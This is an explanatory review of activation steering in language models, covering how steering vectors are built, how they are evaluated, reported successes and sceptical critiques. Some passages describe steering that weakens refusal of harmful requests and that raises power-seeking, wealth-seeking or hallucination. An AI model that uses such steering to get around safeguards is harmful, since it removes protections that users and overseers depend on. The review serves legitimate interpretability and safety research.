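# Activation steering of language models: what the evidence shows, including the failures

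## What activation steering is and how a steering vector is made

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model does while it is running. A language model is a program that continues text. To produce each new word, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Steering changes some of these numbers during the computation but leaves the model's weights, the permanent numbers produced by training, unchanged. In the most common form, the experimenter prepares a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and adds it to the activations every time the model runs. Depending on the vector, the model might flatter its user more or refuse more requests.

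Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found steering vectors by numerical optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, then showed that comparing the activations on two contrasting prompts could give a usable vector without optimisation. The field then grew quickly, partly under the name "representation engineering", which also covers some methods that edit weights. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from a single year. Researchers still disagree about how far to rely on the technique, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they make the vector and what they count as success.

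### Inside a language model

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of the word "cat", which becomes token 1777. The model then replaces that number with a vector, a list of numbers it learned in training. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model used in many steering experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries.

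Each token's vector now passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that "river" came before it. It also has a small network called an MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. This makes steering possible, because a vector added from outside after layer 13 becomes part of what every later layer works from.

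After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

"Activation" can mean any intermediate number in this process, but in most steering papers it means the residual stream at one layer and one token. Changing it requires direct access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot steer it this way.

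### The difference-of-means recipe

The standard method comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The experimenter starts with a behaviour and a set of paired examples. Suppose the behaviour is a preference for small rewards now over large rewards later. One question Braun used offers the model (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars now. The experimenter makes two texts from this question, identical except for their last letter. The positive example ends in B, the short-sighted answer, and the negative example ends in A. Other questions swap the letters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that without this swapping, the vector might capture the difference between the letters instead of the behaviour.

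Next the experimenter runs the model on every text and copies out the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. That gives one pile of positive activations and one of negative activations. The steering vector is the difference between their averages:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts in a pair have in common, such as topic, wording and format. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of quirks in any single question. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds, and Braun chose 250 after checking how many it took for the vector to stabilize.

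At run time, the model is processing some new prompt and the residual stream at the chosen layer has the value h. The experimenter substitutes

h + λv

where λ is the steering strength. A positive λ pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

A toy example with three numbers instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. The positive activations are (2,1,0) and (4,1,2), and the negative ones are (1,1,0) and (1,3,0). The positive mean is (3,1,1) and the negative mean is (1,2,0), so the difference is v = (2,−1,1). If the residual stream on a new prompt is (1,1,1) and the strength is 0.5, the steered value is (1,1,1) + (1,−0.5,0.5) = (2,0.5,1.5). The later layers then process this value as usual. The first pair alone would have given the vector (1,0,0), and the second (3,−2,2). The difference-of-means vector is the average of these pair differences, which may point in rather different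 directions.

Making a steering vector takes little compute, because the model only has to process the examples. Panickssery and colleagues made one in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

### The linear representation hypothesis

An average taken from multiple-choice questions would not obviously have a sensible effect when added to an unrelated conversation. The usual reason to expect one is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) presents this as the assumption behind steering, with honesty and toxicity as its examples. The idea predates today's language models. In 2013, researchers working on word vectors found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as though one direction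 stood for gender and another for royalty.

The hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts are approximately directions, and a strong version, that all or nearly all are. Steering a particular behaviour requires only that the weak version hold for that behaviour. But the direction must do more than correlate with the concept. It must be the same in different contexts, or a vector made from quiz questions would not work in free conversation. Moving further along it must mean more of the concept, or λ would not control the strength of the effect. It should also be at right angles to the directions for other concepts, since otherwise steering along one changes the others too. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for the weak version than for the strong one in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*.

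### Layer, token positions and strength

The method has several settings that nobody has a theory for choosing, so experimenters mostly try a range of values and keep the best.

How well a steering vector works depends heavily on the layer where it is added. Subramani and colleagues could make a 12-layer version of GPT-2 reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly by adding a vector at layer 6 or 7. The same method did badly at the very bottom of the model and worse at the very top. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. They compared layers on the same held-out questions they used to measure the effect, which can make it look somewhat larger than it is. Tan and colleagues used separate questions to choose the layer, and also chose layer 13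 for Llama. For Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, they chose layer 21.

Researchers differ more on which token positions they add the vector to. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every position after the user's prompt, Tan and colleagues at the last position, and Turner and colleagues at the start of the text. According to the survey by Wehner and colleagues, steering at every token can be more effective but also affects the model's other abilities more.

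Experimenters adjust strength more than any other setting. If it is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the text is ruined. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a typical search over strengths from −20 to 20 on two Llama 3.1 models, which found a stable range only between −2 and 2. These numbers can't be compared directly across papers, because λ multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model, the layer and the examples. Some researchers therefore rescale v to a standard length first.

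How experimenters choose λ also affects how good a method looks. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of trying a fixed set of values and keeping the one whose outputs score highest. If the reported score comes from those same outputs, it slightly overstates the method's performance. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem with how they choose a single strength for each method, but they avoid it in their main comparison by reporting how each method behaves across its whole range of strengths.

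### Other kinds of steering

Yang and colleagues compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. The steering methods among them differ in where the direction comes from and how the experimenter uses it.

**Learned steering vectors.** Here the experimenter finds v by gradient descent, that is, by repeatedly nudging it in whatever way improves a score, while the model's weights stay frozen. Subramani and colleagues learned one vector for each target sentence, which showed that such vectors exist but gave nothing reusable. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, learned one vector per behaviour, and their reason was a complaint about the difference of means. They took a question about whether to keep a hoard of buried gold, appended the greedy answer "(A)", added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 continue. The model wrote that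 it could not recommend keeping the gold. If the model does not follow the letter, they argued, its activation at the letter may be a poor record of the behaviour. Their training data are whole responses, one showing the behaviour (T) and one showing its opposite (O), and they choose v to minimise the average of

−log σ( dβ log[p(T | h + dv) / p(T | h)] − dβ log[p(O | h + dv) / p(O | h)] )

Each ratio compares the probability of a response with and without steering. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β limits how far the steered model strays from the original, and d is randomly set to +1 or −1. When d is +1, the loss falls as steering makes T more likely and O less likely. When d is −1, the model is steered with −v and the loss rewards the opposite change, which trains the vector to work in both directions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025)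 describes a simpler objective, which raises the probability of example texts that show the concept, alongside objectives based on preferences between two responses.

**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of components, with only a few active at a time. Each component, or feature, has a direction in activation space. The experimenter looks for a feature that seems to match the concept and adds its direction as a steering vector. Training the dictionary requires no labelled examples, but it takes far more text than the other methods, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Wehner and colleagues note that a search for a concept such as honesty may find no matching feature, and that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict the effect of increasing it.

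Steering can be applied to individual attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer and each add their own output to the residual stream. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered a few selected heads in LLaMA 7B. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of only the top-scoring heads in the truthful direction, each by a multiple of the amount that head's output normally varies along that direction. Selecting heads was meant to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible, but it adds another setting to choose, the number of heads.

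**Function vectors** carry a task rather than a trait. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a model prompts full of worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each attention head's output over many such prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that had the largest effect (ten heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). Adding it to the residual stream makes the model do the task on a prompt without examples. Over six simple tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Some papers use "task vector" for a similar vector that researchers take straight from the residual stream without picking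 out heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026).

**Removal of a direction.** To suppress a concept, an experimenter can subtract exactly as much of its direction as the current activation contains:

h − (h·v / v·v) v

In the toy case above, h·v is 2 and v·v is 6, so the formula subtracts a third of v from (1,1,1) and leaves (1/3, 4/3, 2/3), which has no component along v. This method has no strength to tune. Steering with a negative λ is cruder because it subtracts the same amount whether or not the concept was present. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes a learned vector that can be added to bring out a concept or removed to suppress it.

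A fixed steering strength λ may be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others, so several newer methods compute the strength from the activations. Some switch steering on only when the current activation is similar enough to the steering vector. One method in the comparison by Yang and colleagues pairs a learned direction with a learned gate, so that the strength changes from token to token. These methods add components that need training data and can switch steering on or off at the wrong time.

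### Rival ways to change behaviour

None of this would matter much if simpler methods did the job as well, so a careful study also tests steering against a baseline.

The simplest baseline is prompting, which means telling the model in words what to do, often in a system prompt, an instruction the developer places before the user's message. Prompts can vary a lot in quality. Yang and colleagues separately test a fixed instruction with the concept's name filled in and a short text that another language model writes for each concept.

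Many-shot prompting fills the prompt with dozens or more worked examples of the wanted behaviour, which the model imitates. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts with 50 examples were a strong baseline for truthfulness, though they call this "few-shot" prompting, a term that usually suggests only a handful. Both kinds of prompting work without access to the model's internals, but they use up space in its context window and have no numerical dial like λ.

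Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the behaviour. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which takes much more memory and computation than reading activations. LoRA, the usual way to reduce these requirements, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-8 LoRA addition trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

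Steering and fine-tuning overlap. An MLP layer already adds a constant vector, its bias, to what it computes, and Wehner and colleagues observe that adding a steering vector there is the same as changing that bias. A learned steering vector applied at every token is in effect a very small fine-tune, with one vector of new parameters. Steering remains convenient because the experimenter can adjust its strength or switch it off between requests.

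### Two ways to measure success

Researchers measure the effect of steering either from the probabilities of fixed answers or from a judge's opinion of free text.

With multiple-choice questions, the experimenter measures the probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tested corrigibility, a model's willingness to let developers change it, with questions such as whether it consents to being altered to speak in more slang. Over 50 such questions, Llama 2 13B gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength −1.

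Tan and colleagues prefer the logit difference to probability. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the matching answer minus its raw score for the other one. Both measures always rank answers in the same order, but the same change in logit difference changes the probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88%, while raising it by another 2 adds only ten points. Tan and colleagues record the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line through the results. They call the line's slope steerability, which measures how far the behaviour moves per unit of steering strength. A negative slope means that the vector moves the behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

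This measure is easy to compute and exact, but narrow, since people rarely use a chat model to pick between A and B. The alternative is to let the model write and have a judge, now usually another language model, grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. A single rating can miss the damage when a steered model expresses the wanted concept but writes broken sentences or ignores the question. Yang and colleagues therefore have the judge give three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combine them by the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the combined score zero. A model can also avoid every falsehood by replying "I have no comment", so Li and colleagues multiplied a score for truth by a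 score for informativeness. Their judges were fine-tuned language models, and a check by human raters showed that these slightly overestimated truthfulness.

Free-text ratings and multiple-choice tests can give conflicting results for the same vector. Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings of free text moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tested, including sycophancy. But on the multiple-choice questions, adding the sycophancy vector at strength 1 lowered Llama 2 13B's average probability for the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

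## The case that steering is a general way to control behaviour

Researchers who see steering as a general method of control usually start from the weaknesses of prompting and fine-tuning. A model can fail to follow a prompt. Fine-tuning is more reliable, but each new behaviour needs its own training run, which changes weights that the model's other abilities depend on. A steering vector seems to avoid both problems.

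Wehner and colleagues list the advantages that supporters claim for steering. It can work with few examples, and some methods need no labelled ones. It adds almost no computation when the model runs. A developer can adjust its strength or turn it off for each request, so one copy of a model can serve users who want different things. It tends to do little harm to general ability, and it can be combined with prompting or fine-tuning. In the comparisons they collected, steering also tended to control behaviour better than either of those methods, though this result depends on how well each paper implemented the methods it compared.

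The more ambitious argument is that steering changes what the model represents, whereas a prompt changes only its instructions. If a direction represents honesty, moving the model's activations along it should make the model more honest even in situations that no prompt-writer foresaw. On this view, success would also be evidence that the model uses that direction to represent honesty, because steering along a direction that merely correlated with honesty would not be expected to change the model's output. Hewitt (2026) disputes this inference in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, after training a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. Most of the optimism about steering, though, rests on experimental results, which have been accumulating since 2022.

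### The founding results

Subramani and colleagues learned vectors that made GPT-2 recite chosen sentences. On several kinds of text, the output scored above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Each sentence needed its own optimisation, which Cao and colleagues consider highly impractical in larger models. But Subramani and colleagues also changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews by adding the difference between the vectors for positive and negative reviews. This worked about as well as systems designed for the purpose.

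Turner and colleagues steered without the optimisation. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added five times the difference at layer 6. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Similarly, a vector made from the word "weddings" changed the topic of a text. The early demonstrations mainly compared the steered model with the unsteered one. A later version of the paper added sentiment and toxicity tests that also compared steering with other methods, including prompting. Cao and colleagues object that the method does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts.

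Li and colleagues tested whether steering makes models more truthful, using TruthfulQA, a public benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions. Steering selected attention heads raised the combined score for truth and informativeness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This result compares steered Alpaca only with unsteered Alpaca. On the original LLaMA 7B, they compared steering with other methods that used the same small share of the benchmark's questions. The unmodified model scored 30.5%, compared with 36.1% after fine-tuning and 43.5% with steering. A prompt with worked examples scored higher, at 49.5%, and adding steering to that prompt raised the score by two points.

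Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering* the same year, and it gave the wider field its name. Wehner and colleagues describe its method for finding an honesty direction as instructing a model to be honest or to lie and taking the difference in its activations. The best version in the paper recomputed the direction for every question and raised Llama 2 13B Chat from 35.9% to 54.0% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The paper compared this version with the unaided model and with an adaptation of Turner and colleagues' method. It needed about three times the computation per question, so it lost one of steering's usual advantages, which is that it adds little computation.

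Panickssery and colleagues made the strongest early claim that steering works generally. They applied one simple method to seven behaviours in Llama 2 and reported that it added to the effects of system prompts and fine-tuning, with little loss of general knowledge. Later audits found that the effect varies greatly between inputs.

To get vectors that worked better in free conversation, Cao and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of whole responses. They tested four "personas", including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 4. Llama's average power-seeking rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 at strength 1 and 1.20 at strength −1. The effect was smaller for a persona that accepts changes making it less helpful and honest, with ratings of 1.50, 1.62 and 1.30 at the same settings. Another vector controlled hallucination,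 the confident statement of false information. Llama's answer agreed that NATO was a multinational rock band when this vector was added, and corrected the question when it was subtracted. They also report large effects in both directions on the model's resistance to harmful requests.

In their main comparisons, Cao and colleagues test their steering vectors only against other steering vectors, those of Panickssery and colleagues and a variant made from free-form text. This gives them good evidence that their vectors are better, but much less evidence for their opening argument, that steering is preferable because fine-tuning is expensive and may damage the model. Their check for damage to general knowledge was reassuring (accuracy on 1,710 exam questions stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, against 45.9% without steering), but they ran it only up to strength 1, while the persona experiments went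 up to 2.

Cao and colleagues also added the power and wealth vectors together, which gave a power-seeking rating of 2.67 and a wealth-seeking rating of 2.30. Each rating was higher than the matching vector achieved alone. They call this synergy, but it could equally mean that the two vectors overlap, so that adding the second partly has the same effect as strengthening the first. Comparing the pair with a single vector of the same total length would help distinguish these explanations.

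The vectors also worked on two other models, Vicuna and a Chinese-language Llama, and they steered the latter even when the questions were in Chinese. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so this is transfer between closely related models.

The most famous demonstration of steering, "Golden Gate Claude", included no benchmark. Anthropic let the public talk to it for a day in May 2024. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They then held that feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model brought the bridge into almost every answer and, when someone asked about its physical form, described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that steering could reach a specific concept inside a large commercial model, but weaker evidence of useful control. Anthropic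 published no comparison with a system prompt demanding the same obsession, and a chatbot that keeps returning to one subject is much less useful. Goedecke, in a commentary on why so few products use steering, observes that Anthropic trains the model when it wants a particular behaviour.

Refusal proved unusually easy to steer. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, a single direction strongly influenced whether the model declined a request. Refusal is a complicated behaviour that developers deliberately train into their models, so the result raised hopes that other such behaviours would be as simple to steer.

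### Choosing the output language

The broadest recent result concerns the language a model replies in. Multilingual models often drift into English or ignore an instruction to use another language, so it makes sense to try something other than a prompt. The language of a reply is also easy to measure, since a program can count Chinese characters. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Llama, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite) and generated about 1.32 million texts.

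Srivastav ran each model on thousands of translated sentence pairs and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which its activations varied most. From the top 150 directions at each layer, Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages. A steering strength of 1 shifted the activations by the average gap between the languages along that direction.

Srivastav searched every layer of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each from a different family. All four reached complete control in both directions between English and Chinese with at least one of the many combinations of layer and strength tested. A text counted as a success if it was at least 80% in the target language and not too repetitive. Across the whole search, between 34.5% and 82.5% of texts succeeded when the target was English, but only 6.6% to 20.9% did when it was Chinese. The search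 deliberately included excessive strengths, so these shares are little guide to performance at a well-chosen setting, but they do show how much harder such a setting is to find when the target is Chinese. The best layers also differed from model to model.

This study has better controls than most of the founding studies. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, the language direction at one setting produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random vector of the same length produced 2.7%, so the effect depended on the vector's direction. When both methods changed the activations by the same amount, the new direction steered the model into Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the older method of Panickssery and colleagues. At a better setting, steering succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for a plain request for Chinese and 95% for the two together. For the reverse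 language switch, the request and the vector each succeeded every time. Srivastav concludes that steering complements prompting. The main text does not compare steering with a fine-tuned model, and it reports the prompting test only for this one small model.

Srivastav also tested the steered model's accuracy on 200 school science questions. Without intervention, the small Qwen answered 92% correctly. Steering at moderate strength made it reason in Chinese on 98% of the questions and lowered accuracy to 80.5%. Prompting produced Chinese reasoning on only 70.5% of the questions, with 85.5% accuracy. The 5-point difference in accuracy between the two methods could be chance in a sample of this size. Most of the loss under steering came from 26 responses without a valid final answer. Accuracy on the other 174 was 92.5%, although those may have been the easier questions. At high strength, every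 response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

The evidence that steered replies keep their meaning is thin. In the clearest successful case, a language-model judge found the original facts intact in 13 of only 18 responses (72.2%). In the main experiments the models wrote no more than 40 tokens, so the results are little evidence of whether a vector can keep a long answer in the chosen language without making it worse.

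### Steering during training

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) extends steering from single behaviours to character traits, and from running a model to training one. It describes an automated way to build a vector from a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions likely to reveal it. The vector is the difference in mean activations between responses with and without the trait. The main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in one Qwen model and one Llama model.

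Chen and colleagues then used the vectors during training, a method they call preventative steering. Fine-tuning on flawed data can give a model an unwanted trait. To prevent this, they added the vector *for* that trait throughout training, which may seem counterintuitive. If the vector already pushes the model towards hallucination, for example, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. The vector is removed after training, which ideally removes the trait too.

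*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tests the idea on a common task, teaching a model new facts. Training a model to state facts it didn't previously know may also make it more likely to state things it doesn't know. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 recent facts, each phrased as 20 different question-and-answer conversations. Another language model scored the trained model's answers to separate questions for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 100.

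Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. Both preventative steering and the usual kind, applied after training, could return the hallucination score to its original level of about 20. Steering after training lowered accuracy on the new facts to 37% and also reduced general knowledge. Preventative steering lowered accuracy only to 79% and left general knowledge intact.

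The result favours steering as a training aid but counts against the more familiar use, because subtracting a hallucination vector at run time made the model lose more than half of what it had just learned. Preventative steering also lacks some of the advertised convenience, since it changes the weights and a developer can't switch it off for one user. The post compares it with plain fine-tuning and run-time steering, but not with the simpler remedy of adding training examples in which the model admits it doesn't know. It also lacks a control with an unrelated-concept vector, which would show whether the trait's own direction mattered.

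A second set of runs used training data that did not encourage the traits. Preventative steering lowered sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to around zero, with a negligible effect on a general knowledge test. This is useful to a developer who does not know which traits a dataset will encourage, because steering against a trait seems to do little harm when the data does not encourage it.

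### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

In November 2026, a form of steering attracted wide attention under another name. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models will soon optimise neural networks directly by reasoning about their weights.

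The small model's main trouble was repetition. It repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems before the edit and on 33.1% after it. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how Astra achieved this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair made progress with a problem, and the other got stuck repeating itself. Astra then used Qwen's residual stream on these texts to compute u, a difference-of-means vector for looping, rescaled to length 1.

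Astra then changed the MLPs in two layers. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, where the weight on each, a₁, a₂ and so on, depends on the current token. Some of the fixed vectors point partly along u, so the model moves towards looping whenever they are active. Astra replaced each vector it selected with

wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

Setting α to 1 removes the part of wⱼ that points along u. Astra settled on 6, which reverses that part and makes it five times as large. It applied this edit to 64 vectors of 1,024 entries in each of the two layers, which accounts for all 131,072 changed weights.

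For any given token, the edited MLP therefore adds its usual output plus su, where

s = −α Σ aⱼ(u·wⱼ)

and the sum runs over the selected vectors. This has the same form as the ordinary steering term λv. The direction is fixed, but the strength s now depends on what the model is processing. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, accordingly argue that Astra had carried out a known kind of activation steering and stored it in the weights. They improved on the edit by training the part that sets the strength while keeping Astra's direction. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own transcripts did.

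On this reading, the edit is one of the better pieces of evidence for steering. Eight short texts were enough to find a direction that multiplied a benchmark score by six. The choice of direction mattered, since Barry reports that on practice problems the unedited model scored about 9%, an edit along a random direction 12.5%, and even a mild edit along u 33%. The model also got better at following instructions, with its score on a standard test rising from 21.0% to 62.3%.

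However, the starting score of 7.9% makes the gain look larger than it is. Qwen's developers ship this model with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off. With that mode on and the same token limit, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% in an independent re-run reported in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). Changing one setting therefore raises the score about as much as the edit does. Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with other simple ways to stop loops, such as different sampling settings or the standard removal of a direction. They also ran Astra only once at each budget. Astra produced the large gain when it had 50 test runs of the small model, but with 25 its edit reached only 14.1%. The successful attempt to find the edit took 20.3 hours, including almost five lost to a service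 outage, according to Franzen (2026) in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) compared Astra's edit with fine-tuning. Syed trained between 140 and 139,750 of the small model's weights on the model's own correct solutions, which took two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, Astra's edit scored 52.1% in Syed's reproduction, and the fine-tuned models scored about 45.6%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the fine-tuned models scored 39.5% and Astra's edit 6.7%. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's fine-tuning scored 62.2% at the longer limit, so the two seem to fix partly different problems.

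Syed's edit was also close to steering. Gradient descent had concentrated its changes on one channel in each of the first three layers. Those channels hardly vary from token to token, so changing the weights there has nearly the same effect as adding a constant to the residual stream. When Syed added three fixed vectors instead of changing the weights, the model did as well as it did with an edit confined to those channels.

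Neither approach appears to have taught the model any mathematics. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They concluded that the edit could remove something that hid an ability but could not add one the model lacked.

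## The case against relying on steering, and the case for limited uses

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers who proposed a method also chose the behaviours and the tests. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes steering look more dependable than it is. Other researchers accept much of this criticism but still want to use steering for a few tasks that prompting does badly.

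### The sceptics' case

Braun and colleagues drew mainly on studies from two research groups they belonged to, including one by Tan and colleagues. In that study, the effect of a difference-of-means vector varied greatly from one input to the next, and for some behaviours irrelevant features of the question caused much of the variation. Many behaviours hardly changed, whichever layer and strength the experimenters tried. Function vectors did well on tasks such as translation, but when researchers used them to change the sentiment of a text, it shifted in the wrong direction. So a developer can't assume that a published method will work on a new behaviour.

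The usual multiple-choice tests can hide these failures. Braun and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Pres and colleagues, which held that a fair test should have the model write open-ended text, examine the probabilities the model gives to different texts as well as the text it produces, allow comparison across behaviours, and include a meaningful baseline. Under these conditions, difference-of-means vectors had less effect on several behaviours than earlier papers had reported.

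Braun and colleagues also complained that each method had its own dataset, on which it did well, and that few papers tested a new method on older data. This has improved since 2024. AxBench, for example, compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same 500 concepts, and another benchmark covers 32 languages. But Yang and colleagues point out that each benchmark covers only part of what matters. AxBench checks for damage only to fluency and instruction-following, so it could miss a loss of factual accuracy or safety.

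According to Braun and colleagues, steering usually makes a model less capable. They say many papers don't check for this or use checks that understate it. In one study they cite, steering sometimes harmed answers to complex questions as much as halving the computation used for the model's original training would have.

They made four recommendations:

1. Develop a theory of when and why steering works, including when a developer should prefer it to fine-tuning on the same contrasting examples.
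2. Invest in shared benchmarks with realistic tasks, such as long conversations and work as an agent, and look for examples where the methods fail.
3. Report the damage, for instance by running short versions of popular benchmarks and measuring how improbable the steered model finds good-quality text. (Some change is natural here, since a model steered away from toxicity ought to find toxic text less probable.)
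4. Look beyond linear methods, because models may represent some concepts in ways that don't correspond to a single direction.

Braun and colleagues concede in a footnote that vectors that worked on the kind of input they came from also tended to work on other kinds. A developer can therefore check whether a vector is generally effective by trying it in a small set of contexts. They also accept that steering may be effective for specific purposes such as refusal, so their position is closer to testing every vector than to giving up on steering. But a small test is better evidence about a vector's average effect than about its effect on individual inputs, and a vector that works well on average can still fail on some of them. Their evidence also came mostly from simple methods, so it is weaker evidence against newer learned vectors.

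Other sceptics doubt that steering has much of an advantage even when it works. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, agrees with the common claim that steering needs little computation and memory, but points out that prompting also needs little. Wu estimates that in a model with 7 billion parameters, even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation for each new token, once the whole text runs to a few thousand tokens. The difference in memory is larger but still small. A 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the memory needed for a 4,096-token context, compared with about 0.02% for a steering vector. Steering also requires the developer to store the vector and build it into the software that runs the model. Wu recommends starting every study with a prompting baseline.

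Training is an even stronger alternative to steering. In an online discussion, *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors?*, one contributor predicted that steering would become best practice because its benefits add to those of prompting and fine-tuning. Another was unsure what steering would add to well-executed training on human feedback. Developers will do that training anyway, and it is already very good at producing average behaviour that looks right to human raters.

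A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that today's successes may not last. Steering is useful only if it is too strong for the model to recover from but too weak to make the model incoherent. As models get better at noticing and correcting odd text in their own output, changing their behaviour should take stronger steering. Unless they also become able to tolerate stronger steering, the usable range will eventually disappear. Some readers objected that the post's small experiment used only the simplest kind of steering, and that methods might improve along with the models. The author replied that any safety measure based on steering would then depend on someone continuing to find better methods, which would still be an uncomfortable position.

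### Turner's revised view

Alex Turner, who helped start the field with *Activation Addition*, became less optimistic about steering after a Gemini project in which learned steering vectors beat prompts on one version of the model but not on a newer one. In a post with Mark Kurzeja, Turner still holds that steering "has targeted applications and provides clues about how LLMs function", but no longer expects it to be a "slam-dunk Pareto improvement", meaning one that raises some benchmark scores without lowering others. Turner also credited Ryan Greenblatt, whose sceptical prediction had been more accurate.

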